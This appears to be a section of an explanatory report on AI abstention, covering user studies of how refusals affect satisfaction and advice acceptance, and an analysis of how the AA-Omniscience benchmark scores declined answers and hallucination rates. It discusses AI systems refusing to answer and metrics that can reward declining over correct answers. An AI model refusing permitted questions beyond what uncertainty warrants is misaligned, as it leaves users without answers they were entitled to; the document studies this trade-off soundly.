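When refusals were rare, adding a reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When refusals were twice as common, adding a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

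Overall ratings of the system, which included whether people intended to use it again, did not differ clearly between the groups. This is only weak evidence against Xing's prediction that users would leave, because at most 22% of the replies were refusals and nobody had another system to switch to. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty did prefer the system that never refused, by 0.41 points.

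Participants also didn't think a system's answers were more accurate if it sometimes refused to answer. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of discernment. But participants in this experiment had no reason to, because half of the answers were false in every group. The refusals hadn't removed a larger share of errors than of correct answers.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured what people do with later advice. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, choosing an option before seeing the AI's advice and then deciding whether to change it. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions, picked at random. The other group always received advice. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted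 how often people followed it:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between experts and non-experts was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts alone was not. About a quarter of participants counted as experts, so the effects in the two groups almost cancel out across the whole sample.

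Abstention seems to have kept the experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first choice was poor, experts in both groups initially followed the advice about equally often (57% and 61%). Later the rate fell to 41% among those who always received advice but was 67% among those who had experienced an abstention. An exploratory analysis also found that abstention had a more favourable effect on experts' final decisions than on other participants'.

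Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to a lower mental burden, because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. The experts did report less effort, but in the statistical model the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point rise, so most of the rise has some other cause.

The advice in this experiment was always sound, and the abstentions were unrelated to uncertainty. The results therefore measure how abstaining affects people's use of later advice, not the benefit of avoiding errors. To estimate L or a for ordinary users, an experiment would need to give one group confident errors they could act on and another group abstentions instead.

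### Where released models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removes questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

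The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with nothing deducted for declining to answer. This corresponds to L = 1 and a = 0, which gives a confidence threshold of 50%. When the original test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, now has the best score on the harder version, 67.

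The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, not by the number it answered. For example, a model with 68.4% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate gets about 22% of all questions wrong (70% of the remaining 31.6%) and declines or partly answers about 9%.

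Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. Since its score is 67, it must get about 12% wrong, which leaves about 9% that it declines or answers partly. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, although only about one in eight of its full answers is wrong.

A model that knows very little can likewise have a low hallucination rate, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

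A score that uses this rate can penalise a model for giving a correct answer instead of saying "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' overall index of model quality gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. At Claude Fable 5.2's figures, these two parts add about 10.04 points to the index. If the model correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 60% because there would be fewer declined questions in the denominator. The total from the two parts would fall slightly, to 10.00.

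Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Neither is in the top three, where the lowest score is 64, so their accuracy can be at most about 65%. If one of them answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would get 4% of the remaining 40% wrong, or about 1.6% of the total, and decline or partly answer the other 38.4%.

If an abstention is worth nothing and an error loses one point, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 points and this hypothetical Gemini scores 58. If partial answers count as abstentions and each abstention leads to a fallback worth 0.8 points, as in the trivia example with a search, Gemini scores higher, by 89 to 74. The two models tie when an abstention is worth about 0.29 points.
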